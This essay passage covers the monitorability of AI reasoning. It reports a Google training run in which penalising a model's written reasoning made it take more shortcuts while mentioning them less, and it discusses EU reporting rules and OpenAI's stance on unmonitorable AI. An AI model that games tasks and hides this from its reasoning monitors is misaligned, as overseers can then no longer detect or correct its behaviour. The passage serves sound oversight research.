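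Developers can also damage readable reasoning by training a model on what it writes there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any product, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a passage from that report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google says that shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the accidental penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its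 reasoning. However, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a small amount of such training can produce models that are both more capable and better behaved, so a developer that avoids it to keep the reasoning honest may give up an immediate improvement.

Rules could make it harder for developers to give up readable reasoning without anyone noticing. The 2025 position paper, which Pachocki co-wrote, asked developers to evaluate and report how readable their models' reasoning is. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that under the EU's code of practice, developers do this in a filing to the EU's AI Office. A filing can alert regulators that a model's reasoning has become harder to read, but it does not pay the developer for keeping it readable.

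Pachocki has also warned against a race towards AI that nobody can monitor. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his position as a promise that OpenAI will hold back from building still larger systems if necessary, and a warning that it cannot solve the problem alone. Pachocki may well mean it, but the promise has a likelihood ratio close to 1 until OpenAI has to give something up to keep it, because a developer that cared only about profit could make the same promise without giving anything up.
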